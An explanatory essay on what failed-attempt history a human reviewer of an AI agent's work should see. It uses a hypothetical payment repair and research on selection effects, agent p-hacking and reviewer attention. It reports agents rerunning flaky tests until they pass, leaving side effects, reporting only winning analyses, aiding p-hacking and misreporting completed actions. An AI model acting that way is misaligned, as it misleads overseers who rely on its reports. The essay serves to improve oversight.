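# How Much Failed-Attempt History a Human Reviewer of AI Agent Work Should Be Shown

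## What is failed-attempt history, and what is a reviewer asked to decide?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next step, often for hours with nobody watching. A run is the agent's work on one assigned task, from the instruction to the handover. Long runs contain many failures, such as commands that return errors, fixes that break something else and ideas that don't work. Failed-attempt history is the record of those failures. When the run ends, a human reviewer has to accept the work, reject it or send it back. The reviewer can be shown all of this history, some of it or none.

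The failed-attempt history is part of the log, the complete time-ordered record of the run's messages, commands, tool outputs and errors. Researchers also call the log a trace, a transcript or a trajectory. The harness, the software around the model that executes its commands, can record those commands independently of the model's account of them. Along with the result, the reviewer usually gets a work report, which is much shorter than the log and often written by the agent.

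Much of what agents do fails. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Failed runs accounted for 59.2% of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and 90.2% of the cost. These figures cover only whole runs that failed, so they don't measure failure within successful runs, which are the runs a reviewer mostly sees.

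### An invented example: the payment repair

In a hypothetical case, a shop's payment code sometimes charges customers twice. An engineer gives the repair to an agent in the evening, and a result is ready by morning.

The agent tried six candidates, or distinct versions of the solution, overnight and submitted the sixth. It ran the test suite, the shop's collection of automatic checks, on the sixth candidate three times without changing it between runs. The suite failed twice and then passed. The network was also unreliable, and the agent's tools automatically repeated commands after timeouts, 23 times in all.

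The agent considered attaching a unique tag, called an idempotency key, to each payment request so that the payment provider could recognise repeats. It dropped the idea only because it lacked a credential. One of the five discarded candidates had changed a timeout setting, and the agent never changed it back. The log is 180,000 words long and would take twelve hours to read at 250 words a minute.

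An attempt is one candidate that reached a check it could pass or fail. All six candidates reached the test suite, so the run contains six attempts. A retry runs the same thing again unchanged. The second and third test runs on the sixth candidate were retries, and so were the 23 repeats after timeouts. These two groups should be counted separately, because a network timeout has little to do with the quality of the repair, while a test suite that fails twice and then passes on identical code changes the evidence that the repair works.

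An abandoned approach is a line of work that the agent stopped pursuing. It is ruled out if evidence counted against it, and deferred if the agent stopped for lack of time, access or priority. The unique tag was deferred. The agent saw nothing to suggest that it would fail, and it may have been the best idea of the night. A count of candidates does not include it, because it never became one.

### Kinds of failure

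An error line in a log can mean that the agent blundered. It can also mean that something was missing from its surroundings, or that a sensible check came back with the answer "no". Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, had to separate these cases for a practical reason: they wanted to retrain a model on its own successful runs without teaching it to copy the mistakes in them. A second model acted as judge and went through each agent run step by step. For every command it asked four things:

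- Did the command satisfy the tool's interface?
- Did it do what the agent meant it to do?
- Were the files, sessions and dependencies that it needed in place?
- What does the output prove actually ran?

A command could fail this examination even if it finished without an error message. Reasonable probes that found nothing stayed in the training data, while confirmed errors were removed even when the agent later recovered and finished the task.

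Zhang and colleagues were choosing text to train on, but a reviewer who has to accept or reject work also needs to know about versions the agent threw away, ideas it gave up and traces it left behind. This makes seven kinds in all.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Passing tool error | A command stops on a network timeout and works when repeated, as happened in the payment run. |
| Missing prerequisite | The agent needs the payment provider's system but has no credential for it. |
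| Reasonable probe with a negative result | An agent fixing a slow web page looks for a script that loads twice and finds none. |
| Faulty action, later corrected | A model solving a counting problem arrives at 1,024, notices a constraint it had overlooked and corrects the answer to 1,007. |
| Discarded candidate | Any of the first five versions of the payment repair. |
| Abandoned approach | The unique tag for payment requests. |
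| Failure that left side effects | The discarded candidate whose changed timeout setting is still in place. |

The counting problem is a real case from Zhang and colleagues. A later version of the same model made the same mistake on the same problem, never went back to it, and submitted 1,024, which was wrong. Up to the point where the earlier version corrected itself, the two records contain the same error. A list of errors that didn't note whether each was corrected would therefore describe both runs in the same way, although only the earlier version reached the right answer.

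The kinds overlap. The missing credential was first an unmet prerequisite and then the reason an approach was deferred, and the timeout setting belongs to a candidate that no longer exists. A work report that sorts events by kind therefore has to let one event appear under two headings, or at least link them. Otherwise the reader learns that a credential was missing but not that an approach was deferred because of it.

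Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a successful run is material of this sort, using the share of text that their judge cut from answers which had already passed an automatic check. Over the first 100 steps of training, that share fell slightly in mathematics, from 11.6% to 9.3%, and rose in programming, from 22.7% to 28.1%. They then sorted a sample of 1,185 answers that contained cuts. In mathematics, mistakes followed by a visible correction were the main category in about 70% of the answers. In programming, the main category was redundant exploration, at 68% early in training and 77% later. These figures are only a rough guide to what a long repair job would contain, because they come from single answers rather than overnight runs and a model did the sorting. They do suggest that most failure history in successful programming work consists of detours that ended up not mattering,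 and that the few entries that matter to a reviewer are hard to find among them.

Liu and colleagues propose a format that would separate out some of those entries. Their research record includes a branching history with five types of entry: question, decision, experiment, dead end and pivot. A dead-end entry records the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. This suits an approach that the evidence ruled out, but it fits the unique tag poorly, because there the agent learned only that it lacked a credential. None of the five types is specifically for work that someone could resume later.

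### Keeping the record and showing it

Laboratories have long required failures to be recorded. NIH (2024), the US government's medical research agency, tells its scientists to enter all data in the electronic notebook, including outliers and failed, contradictory and incorrectly performed experiments. Researchers correct errors rather than remove them, and the software tracks each correction. The Irish medical university RCSI similarly tells researchers who use paper notebooks to include every result, positive or negative, and never to tear out a page.

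Drug regulators have turned the same habit into a checklist called ALCOA+, which the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). ALCOA means that data must be attributable (to whoever generated them), legible (and permanent), contemporaneous (written down as the event happens), original (the first record or a certified true copy) and accurate. The plus sign adds complete (the whole set), consistent (free of self-contradiction), enduring (lasting as long as anyone may need them) and available (ready for review or inspection).

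The requirement that data be "complete" covers failed attempts. MHRA allows a company to exclude data from its analysis only with a documented scientific justification, and the company must still keep the excluded data in a form that lets someone else check whether the exclusion was valid. In the US, FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (current good manufacturing practice) (2018) takes the same position. Laboratories must keep passing, failing and suspect results in the record, along with obvious errors. They must also capture and investigate aborted instrument runs, and if they reprocess a measurement, they may not save only the final result.

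None of this settles how much a given person has to read, since the nine words describe only the record itself. NIH asks the scientist in charge of a laboratory to review new entries "periodically" and gives no further detail. MHRA wants review in proportion to risk and does not expect companies to routinely check their data forensically. Reviewers of an audit trail (the automatic history of who changed what, and when) can skip events such as logins and keystrokes. They may also work from an exception report, the output of a validated search for abnormalities that the company defined in advance.

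The separation is only partial, though. FDA requires the quality unit, the people who decide whether a batch of medicine can be released, to receive the full batch record, including any result the company invalidated and the investigation that justified doing so. Whoever reviews the record must also review the history of changes to its data. MHRA warns that summary reports may leave out critical supporting data. One question it suggests for routine review, "is this the only data generated as part of this activity?", would suit the payment repair well. A drug company may therefore leave out the keystrokes when it presents work to its reviewers, but it must include any failed test it has decided to disregard.

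A draft revision of the European rules, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, adds a tenth word, "traceable". Medicines inspectors from the EU and an international inspectors' association prepared it together. Where a company continuously monitors a validated process, the draft would let automatic reports shrink to summaries and exceptions, provided that the person who releases the batch can see every record when they decide. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that regulators had finished reviewing comments on the chapter, but it was not yet among the texts due to be published soon. Allowing such summaries for agents' work would be risky, because the draft's allowance depends on a process that the company has already shown to work the same way every time, and an agent improvising a repair overnight is not such a process.

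Guidance written for agents has begun to make the same separation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. It separately asks for interfaces in which end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds the condition that the record have completeness as well as integrity, meaning that no entries are missing and none have been altered. If someone cuts the two failed test runs out of the payment log and then applies a fresh digital signature, the file can pass a check for tampering and still mislead everyone who opens it.

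Keeping a record of an agent's work takes little effort. Liu and colleagues point out that when a researcher works through an agent, every design choice and abandoned direction already exists as machine-readable text, whereas earlier schemes for saving negative results failed because they made extra work for scientists. Reading the record takes far more effort, and few people read full logs. A shop can store all 180,000 words of the payment log for practically nothing and still not know which parts the engineer should look at before breakfast.

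### What the reviewer has to decide

That depends on what the engineer is deciding, and "accept or reject" covers at least four questions.

The obvious decision is whether the result is right, which here means whether the sixth candidate stops the double charges. To decide this, the engineer wants the history of the checks that the work had to pass, especially the two failures before it passed. The 23 network timeouts and a typing error that the agent fixed hardly matter.

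A correct result can still be unsafe to adopt. The changed timeout setting is the clearest case in the payment run. Even if the repair is flawless, the shop's payment system may behave oddly next week because of a version the agent discarded. To judge whether the result is safe to adopt, the engineer needs to know what the run changed and did not change back, including changes made by discarded versions.

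The engineer also has to decide what to do next. If they send the work back, or want a sturdier fix later, the deferred tag is probably the most valuable entry in the log, and the discarded candidates could help the next agent avoid repeating them. There is some evidence that such records help. When Liu and colleagues gave agents the preserved failures of earlier runs on five open-ended research tasks, the records sped up progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches that the earlier runs had not.

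Last, the engineer may be deciding whether to trust this agent with longer runs, wider permissions or less supervision. Corrected mistakes matter for this decision, even though they may make no difference to tonight's repair, because they are evidence of how the agent works that a clean final result hides. In the payment run, this decision overlaps with the previous one. Trying the unique tag means giving the agent a credential for the payment provider's system, and this agent reran a failing test suite until it passed and left a setting changed.

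## When should failed attempts change what a reviewer believes?

Earlier failures can affect how confident a reviewer should be in a result a lot or not at all, depending mostly on the check the result finally passed.

### When a check settles the matter

Suppose an agent submits a proof of a theorem in a formal language, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed rules of logic, accepts it. Even if the agent failed 400 times first, those failures have no bearing on whether the proof is right, because the checker rejects wrong proofs however many the agent submits. The reviewer should still confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they asked for, since an agent that couldn't prove the original might have proved a weaker version. They can do this by reading the theorem's statement, without any history of failed attempts.

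Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the reason plain. Let p be the probability that the work is right before the check, s the probability that right work passes, and f the probability that wrong work passes. Then:

P(right, given a pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

For a proof checker, f is zero, so the answer is 1 for any nonzero p. Earlier failures could only have changed the answer by changing p, so they have no effect here.

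Some debugging results can also be checked directly, so it doesn't matter how many wrong guesses the agent made first. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. When one metric looked odd, the agent found that the metric was being counted twice on days when experiment versions rotated. Anyone can confirm that by looking at the duplicated data.

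Most checks on agents' work are weaker. A test suite can fail good code because the network dropped out, or it can pass code that is wrong, which is a false pass. Once f is above zero, the failures before the pass matter, and how much they matter depends on whether the agent reran the same candidate or moved on to a new one.

### Rerunning the same candidate

In the payment run, the test suite failed twice on the sixth candidate and then passed on identical code. Suppose that before any test the engineer thinks this candidate is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose also that right code passes the suite in 95% of runs and wrong code in 30%. (These rates are invented.) A work report could describe the three test runs in at least three ways, all of them true:

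| Line in the work report | Probability if the code is right | Probability if the code is wrong | Resulting probability that the code is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tests pass", which the engineer takes to mean one run | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| "Passed within three runs" | 99.99% | 65.7% | 60% |
| "Failed twice, then passed" | 0.24% | 14.7% | about 2% |

The drop in the last row is steep because a failure is much stronger evidence here than a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that the code is right by 95/30, or about 3, while a failure divides them by 70/5, or 14. Two failures and a pass therefore turn even odds into roughly 62 to 1 against.

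An engineer who reads "passed within three runs" can't tell which run passed, though the phrase sounds like full disclosure. Code that passes on the first run is 76% likely to be right, compared with 18% on the second and 2% on the third, and these cases call for quite different decisions.

This calculation assumes that the three outcomes are independent once we know whether the code is right, which can easily be false. If the payment provider's test system was down during the first two runs, any code would have failed them, so those failures carry no information and the probability that the code is right goes back to 76%. The engineer needs to know why the runs failed as well as how often. The pass rates matter too. If the suite is so unreliable that right code passes only 60% of the time, code that failed twice and then passed is about 40% likely to be right.

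The engineer could also rerun the suite instead of reading the history. Under the original rates, eight more passes in a row would raise the probability from 2% to over 99%, with less effort than reading any part of a 180,000-word log. This works only against random failures, though. If no test in the suite would catch the double charge, wrong code will pass every time, so repeated passes add no evidence.

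### Moving on to a new candidate

The five discarded candidates are different, because the failure of one piece of code is not direct evidence against another. Suppose the engineer knows from long experience that 30% of this agent's candidates for such repairs are right. With the same pass rates as before, a candidate that passes one test run is then 58% likely to be right, whether it was the agent's first or its sixth. The five earlier failures don't change that estimate, because the engineer already knew how often the agent gets things right.

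Usually nobody knows how likely the agent's candidates are to be right. Suppose the engineer thinks the bug is equally likely to be within the agent's reach, in which case 30% of its candidates are right, or mostly beyond it, in which case 2% are. The first candidate then starts with a 16% chance of being right, and a pass raises this to about 38%.

Before testing the sixth candidate, the engineer has seen five straight failures. Such a run has a probability of 3.3% if the bug is within reach and 15.3% if it is mostly out of reach. The failures therefore lower the chance that the bug is within reach from 50% to 18%, and the chance that the next candidate is right from 16% to 7%. If that candidate passes, its chance of being right rises to only about 19%, half of what it would have been after a pass on the first candidate.

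This calculation assumes that the agent tested each candidate once, that the test results are independent, and that candidates for a bug of a given difficulty are right or wrong independently of one another. It also assumes that the agent learned nothing between attempts, which is doubtful. An agent that reads its error messages should do better on the sixth candidate than on the first, which would make 19% too low. But the agent may have learned to pass the tests without fixing the bug. If that doubled the false-pass rate to 60%, the answer would be about 11%. The number of candidates alone doesn't help the engineer tell which happened, but a sentence on what changed between the fifth and the sixth might.

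The payment run contains both patterns, with five failed candidates followed by a repair that failed its tests twice and then passed. Combining them gives the repair about a 0.1% probability of being correct. A probability this low should make the engineer question the assumptions behind it before doubting the repair. If an outage caused the first two test failures, they would not count against the code, and the probability would return to 19%.

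Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, imagines this pair of cases in drug testing. In the first, a laboratory measures ten treatments and picks the one with the best average. A Bayesian who already has a firm view of how good such treatments tend to be need not correct for its being the best of ten. In the second, the laboratory takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them into ten groups of 20 and reports only the best group. The Bayesian then has to allow for the selection, because the nine unreported groups are measurements of the same treatment.

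Senn's earlier paper, *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), simulated the first situation. Half the time the simulation picked one of ten drugs at random, and half the time it picked the one with the highest measured effect. Drugs with the same measured effect had the same true effect on average, however they were picked. This was no longer true when the drugs belonged to a family whose overall quality was uncertain. The other drugs' results then gave information about the family, just as the five failed repairs give information about the bug.

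That information can raise a reviewer's confidence as well as lower it. In Senn's worked example, the best drug in a family scores 3 and the others average 1, where a typical drug would score 0. Depending on how alike drugs in a family are, the estimate for the best one can be lower or higher than it would be from its own score alone. Similarly, five discarded repairs that each stopped most of the double charges would be encouraging even though all five failed the test suite, but a reviewer told only that five repairs failed wouldn't know about this partial success.

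### Showing only the winner

So far the engineer has known about the failures. Reporting only the best of several results creates a distortion called a selection effect, and two formulas give its size.

If an agent tries N wrong candidates and each has probability a of falsely passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − a)^N. With a = 0.05 and N = 20, this is 64%. At the payment suite's false-pass rate of 30%, six wrong candidates would produce at least one pass 88% of the time.

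The other formula is for scores. Suppose N variants of a program are equally good and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best score will on average lie above the true value by

N ∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all x. For 20 variants this comes to about 1.87. If the noise in a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 identical variants will look like an improvement of 3.7 points.

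| Worthless tries | Chance of at least one false pass (5% each) | Average best score, in standard deviations above the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

Both formulas again assume independent tries. Twenty small variations on one idea tend to pass or fail together, so the real inflation is usually smaller than they predict. Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes the inflation on average.

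An engineer who knows the agent's success rate can ignore the earlier failures, even though a false pass becomes nearly certain as the number of tries grows. The 64% is the chance that a run in which every candidate is wrong still ends with one to hand over. The 58% in the previous example is the chance that a candidate which passed is right, and an engineer who calculates it from the agent's success rate has already accounted for false passes. An engineer who knows neither that rate nor how many candidates failed has no basis for making that adjustment.

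### The dispute over unseen tries

Statisticians have argued for more than sixty years about whether unreported attempts, and the rule someone used to decide when to stop trying, are part of the evidence.

One side accepts the likelihood principle, which states that all the evidence the data contain about competing hypotheses lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. What the experimenter planned, or would have done had the data come out differently, is irrelevant. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that a series of n observations means the same whether or not the experimenter had planned to stop at n. The payment calculation is consistent with this principle. After two fails and then a pass, the code is about 2% likely to be right, whether the agent had planned three runs or had planned to continue until it got a pass.

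The other side is error statistics, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. An agent that reruns a flaky test suite until it passes is certain to get wrong code through eventually, so on this view the final pass hardly counts as a test of the code.

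Mayo's main example is a clinical trial that finds no benefit. The researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, occupation and medical history until finding a subgroup in which the treated patients did better. The data fit the hypothesis about that subgroup very well, but the search was almost certain to find some hypothesis that fit. Mayo objects that the search had little chance of showing the subgroup claim was false if it was. One Bayesian answer is that we should have found the claim implausible to begin with, but Mayo argues that it may be perfectly plausible.

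Wagenmakers wrote in 2007 that mathematical analysis contradicts some people's feeling that stopping when the results look good is cheating. Mayo objects that this analysis relies on the measure of evidence that is in dispute. She also accepts that some searching is harmless, such as continuing until one can explain an effect known to be real. The Meta agent's search would fall under this exception, since it kept looking until it knew why a metric was off.

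The disagreement matters less for a rerun test suite, because a mathematical bound limits how often the full record can mislead a reviewer when there are just two hypotheses with definite probabilities, fixed in advance. If the code is wrong, the chance that the record ever favours "right" by c to 1 is at most 1 in c, however the agent decides when to stop. In the payment case, a record favours "right" by 10 to 1 after two passes at the start, which happens 9% of the time with wrong code. If the first run fails, it takes five straight passes to reach that ratio. However many times the agent reruns the suite, wrong code has only about a 10% chance of ever producing such a record, provided that the engineer sees every run. Mayo discusses this bound and notes that it breaks down for hypotheses that cover a range of values or that someone picked after seeing the data. Such hypotheses are normal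 in data analysis, so the dispute remains unresolved there.

Both sides, however, require a reviewer to account for how the results they see were selected. The likelihood principle applies to the data observed, and the engineer has seen a work report rather than the log. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What this report implies depends on how they chose which flips to report. If they had decided beforehand to report those three, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

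A Bayesian reviewer therefore has to ask how the agent chose what to report, and an error statistician has to ask how often such a choice would make wrong work look right. The two disagree only about a reviewer who has seen everything. Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of discarding evidence just because somebody selected it. A report of "passed within three runs" still raises even odds to 60%, though not to 76%.

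### Searching through analyses

The payment suite at least tests what the engineer cares about, but data analysis often has no such check. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this is why the success of coding agents does not carry over to science. A coding agent runs each candidate against tests and specifications, so its iterations eliminate wrong programs. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can try different exclusions, adjustments and models, but none of them adds new facts about nature. Every iteration increases the number of defensible explanations, and only new experiments can reduce it.

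In a demonstration of how easy this is, two agents assigned opposite goals analyzed the same US health survey from 2017–2018. Agent A reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real link. Agent B found no link, with a p-value of 0.855.

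The demonstration is weaker than it sounds because Fa and Culjak told each agent which conclusion to support and largely how to reach it. They told Agent A to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for income, education, body mass and smoking, and Agent B to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The estimates also don't really conflict. Agent B's 95% confidence interval, rescaled to 10 nmol/L, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes Agent A's estimate of −0.045. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. The conclusions, "there is a link" and "there is no evidence of one", do conflict, and a reviewer who received only one report would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

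Their contrast between software and science also seems overstated. An agent rerunning a flaky test suite until it passes is closer to data analysis, as they describe it, than to software. The important difference is how strong the check is, and both fields have weak checks.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, ran a much more careful experiment in which nobody told the agents what to find. They took four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two short, one-paragraph personas with opposing beliefs and gave each persona to 20 agents. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models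 in each of ten rounds, saw its earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

The reports followed the personas on all four questions. On immigration, the agents could be compared with 42 human research teams, whose results from the same data also differed by political leaning. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the human teams. Measured by statistical significance, it was nearly nine times as large. A smaller gap between the agents remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

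Hardly any of this was visible in the finished reports. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) as free of major errors. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). They worked from structured summaries about as detailed as a typical publication. The 78% is a rough figure because the human reviewers didn't agree especially well. Still, analyses from both camps passed, which suggests that the bias came from choosing among acceptable analyses and could not be found by inspecting a single one.

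In the logs, the two personas' results were nearly the same in the first round. The gap widened with each round as the agents moved towards different kinds of model, and widened again when each agent picked its final model. Two agents got practically the same negative estimate for immigration, but one treated it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that adjusted for them.

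Showing the reviewer all 100 models instead of one reveals bias in the agent's final choice, but not bias in its exploration, because the log doesn't include models the agent never tried. Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with analyses by many other agents, some with opposing personas and some with none. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. For typical analyses, 5% of m-values should fall below 0.05. Among the results reported by human teams studying immigration, 13.5% did, and among their statistically significant results, 40% did.

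A low m-value is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If most analysts make the same mistake, an analyst who avoids it will have a low m-value. The value also depends on which agents and personas are used for comparison, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge, although a second model and harness agreed with the first on 93% of the cases below 0.05. The method is cheap. One agent's run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the whole comparison set for the immigration question cost about $100.

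### P-hacking by agents in use

Trying analyses until one crosses the conventional significance threshold is known as p-hacking. The same low prices make it easy outside the laboratory, as Daley and colleagues found with Meta's agent. In some sessions (they don't say how many), the agent gave staff advice such as dropping days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for this kind of help outright. One asked whether the new version came out significantly ahead in any seven-day period, and another asked for a valid reason to exclude an inconvenient date. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches, but each further comparison now takes seconds.

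Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. It lets people search freely when debugging a metric, but expects a product launch decision to be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed beforehand. Reviews of agents' work could follow a similar rule. The reviewer should see failed attempts to show that something works, but failed guesses about why something broke can stay in the log.

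A fresh check can sometimes replace the history of failed attempts. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) looked at researchers who use a language model to label data and adjust the prompt or settings until the labels support their claim. Rerunning the final set-up on the same model doesn't guard against this, because it may well give the same result. They propose that the researcher publish the full procedure in advance and then run it on the next suitable model released, which nobody could have tuned it for.

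They tested this on two questions where the true effect was zero. One was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, the next model failed to reproduce the false effect in about 73% of cases on each question. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared. Some of these effects were probably due to chance, since a rate of 53% on 100 pairs of food diaries counted as a successful hack when the true rate was 50%. Weeding out chance results is part of what a fresh check is for, so this hardly counts against the method. But about a quarter of the false effects survived, so the history of the search still matters after one new check of this kind.

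### When the result is right anyway

A reviewer may want the history even when a proof checker guarantees the proof. One reason is that failed attempts can have side effects, like the timeout setting left over from the payment run. An agent that spent three days on failed proofs may have filled a shared disk or replaced a software library that colleagues depend on, and the checker doesn't test for either.

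Failed attempts also cost money. If the payment repair is correct and the engineer sees only the sixth candidate, they might budget for the next similar repair at about a sixth of what this one cost.

The number of failures can also help the engineer choose a next step. Under the assumptions above, if the sixth candidate is also wrong, a seventh of the same sort has only about a 6% chance of being right. The engineer would then probably do better to supply the missing credential and have the agent try the unique tag.

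## Do reviewers find the failures when they are given the full log?

An engineer has to find this history in the log before using it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and estimated that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At about 240 words a minute, the 180,000-word payment log takes 12.5 hours to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need 10 to 17 hours. A log full of code and error messages presumably takes longer to read than the ordinary prose these speeds are based on.

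The payment log is fairly long for an agent run. *Interlock* (2026) gives lengths for 32,370 completed agent runs. The average was about 84,000 tokens and 42 tool calls, and one run in twenty was longer than 171,000 tokens. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, the average run would take over four hours to read, and a 171,000-token run would take about nine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs on the Vending-Bench benchmark exceed 20 million tokens, which would take about six months to read full-time.

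Most steps in a log don't help a reviewer check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 logs from agents that look things up on the web. Only 25% of the steps helped show how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were navigation, abandoned searches and failed actions. The labelling took about 20 hours, even though the logs were short, averaging 12 steps.

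However, their labelling rule excluded failed attempts. This is reasonable for a question like "what is the cheapest student flat in Detroit?", where the listings page shows the answer if the agent set the right filters. In the payment run, the same rule would exclude the two failed test runs, which are the best evidence against the repair.

Even people who are looking for errors in logs struggle to find them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators read logs of failed runs to identify the step that had caused each failure. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. They also knew in advance that every run had failed, which a reviewer would not know. *SearchAuditor* (2026) rejected unaided reading as too slow for its failed runs, which averaged 65,000 tokens. A language model marked suspicious passages first, and people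 then checked each one.

### What twelve reviewers did with a log

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an agent's work with a step-by-step log. (Two later studies in the paper tried other displays.) The twelve participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its log shows the plan, each action with a description, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that can be opened from the corresponding action. Participants ran three tasks at the same time, to encourage multitasking.

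| Task | Wrong outcomes among completed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 | The basket held fewer items than the log reported |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

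The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium runs. Three of the six participants in those runs noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer.

The participants' habits partly explain these results. Four focused on the final answer rather than the log. Another four looked further only if something in the answer seemed unlikely or wrong. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

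Opening the log only when something looks wrong works for failures that are visible in the result, such as an absurd total or an empty column. An estimated ticket price doesn't raise suspicion, because the saving calculated from it looks as ordinary as a correct one. The problem with the payment repair would be even harder to notice, since the engineer sees a passing test suite and has no reason to ask how many runs it took.

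Reading the log didn't always help either. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that all three items were in the basket and believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. Looking at the basket would have been quicker and more reliable.

The study was small, with one-hour sessions and tasks the researchers designed to cause errors some of the time. Every participant had the log, so the results can't show how much it helped. The wrong outcomes include cases where the participant spotted a problem but failed to fix it, so 10 out of 12 is not a rate of missed errors. The study does show that experienced people with a complete log on the screen can still accept an answer based on a guess.

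*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb rather than reviewing the work in full. It also describes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced.

### Attention in code review and approval prompts

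Much larger studies of reviewers' attention come from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's change before it is added to the shared code. Most of this research predates agents or doesn't separate out their work. The reviewers also saw only the finished change, not the author's failed attempts, so the results may not apply to agent logs.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review a change spread over five files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for half the participants. When the file with an unchecked corner case came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Position had no significant effect on whether people found the other defect, a missing "break" statement. Participants had the first file on screen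 for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

Each file was at most 63 lines long, so attention was already declining within about 300 lines of code. Most participants said position had made no difference to them. An engineer who reads the payment log from the top would reach the sixth candidate's test runs near the end.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real changes from 182 projects. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But the link with later bugs was weak. Developers later had to fix bugs in 56.7% of the files shown first and 61.5% of those shown thirtieth, and changes of around ten files had fewer bugs than smaller or larger ones. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix, perhaps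 because difficult files get more comments and also have more bugs.

Older research mostly favours small changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2019 study that found review more effective for smaller changes, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. Shorter is not always better, though, given the ten-file result. A very small change may give the reviewer too little context to judge it, and the same could be true of a very short work report.

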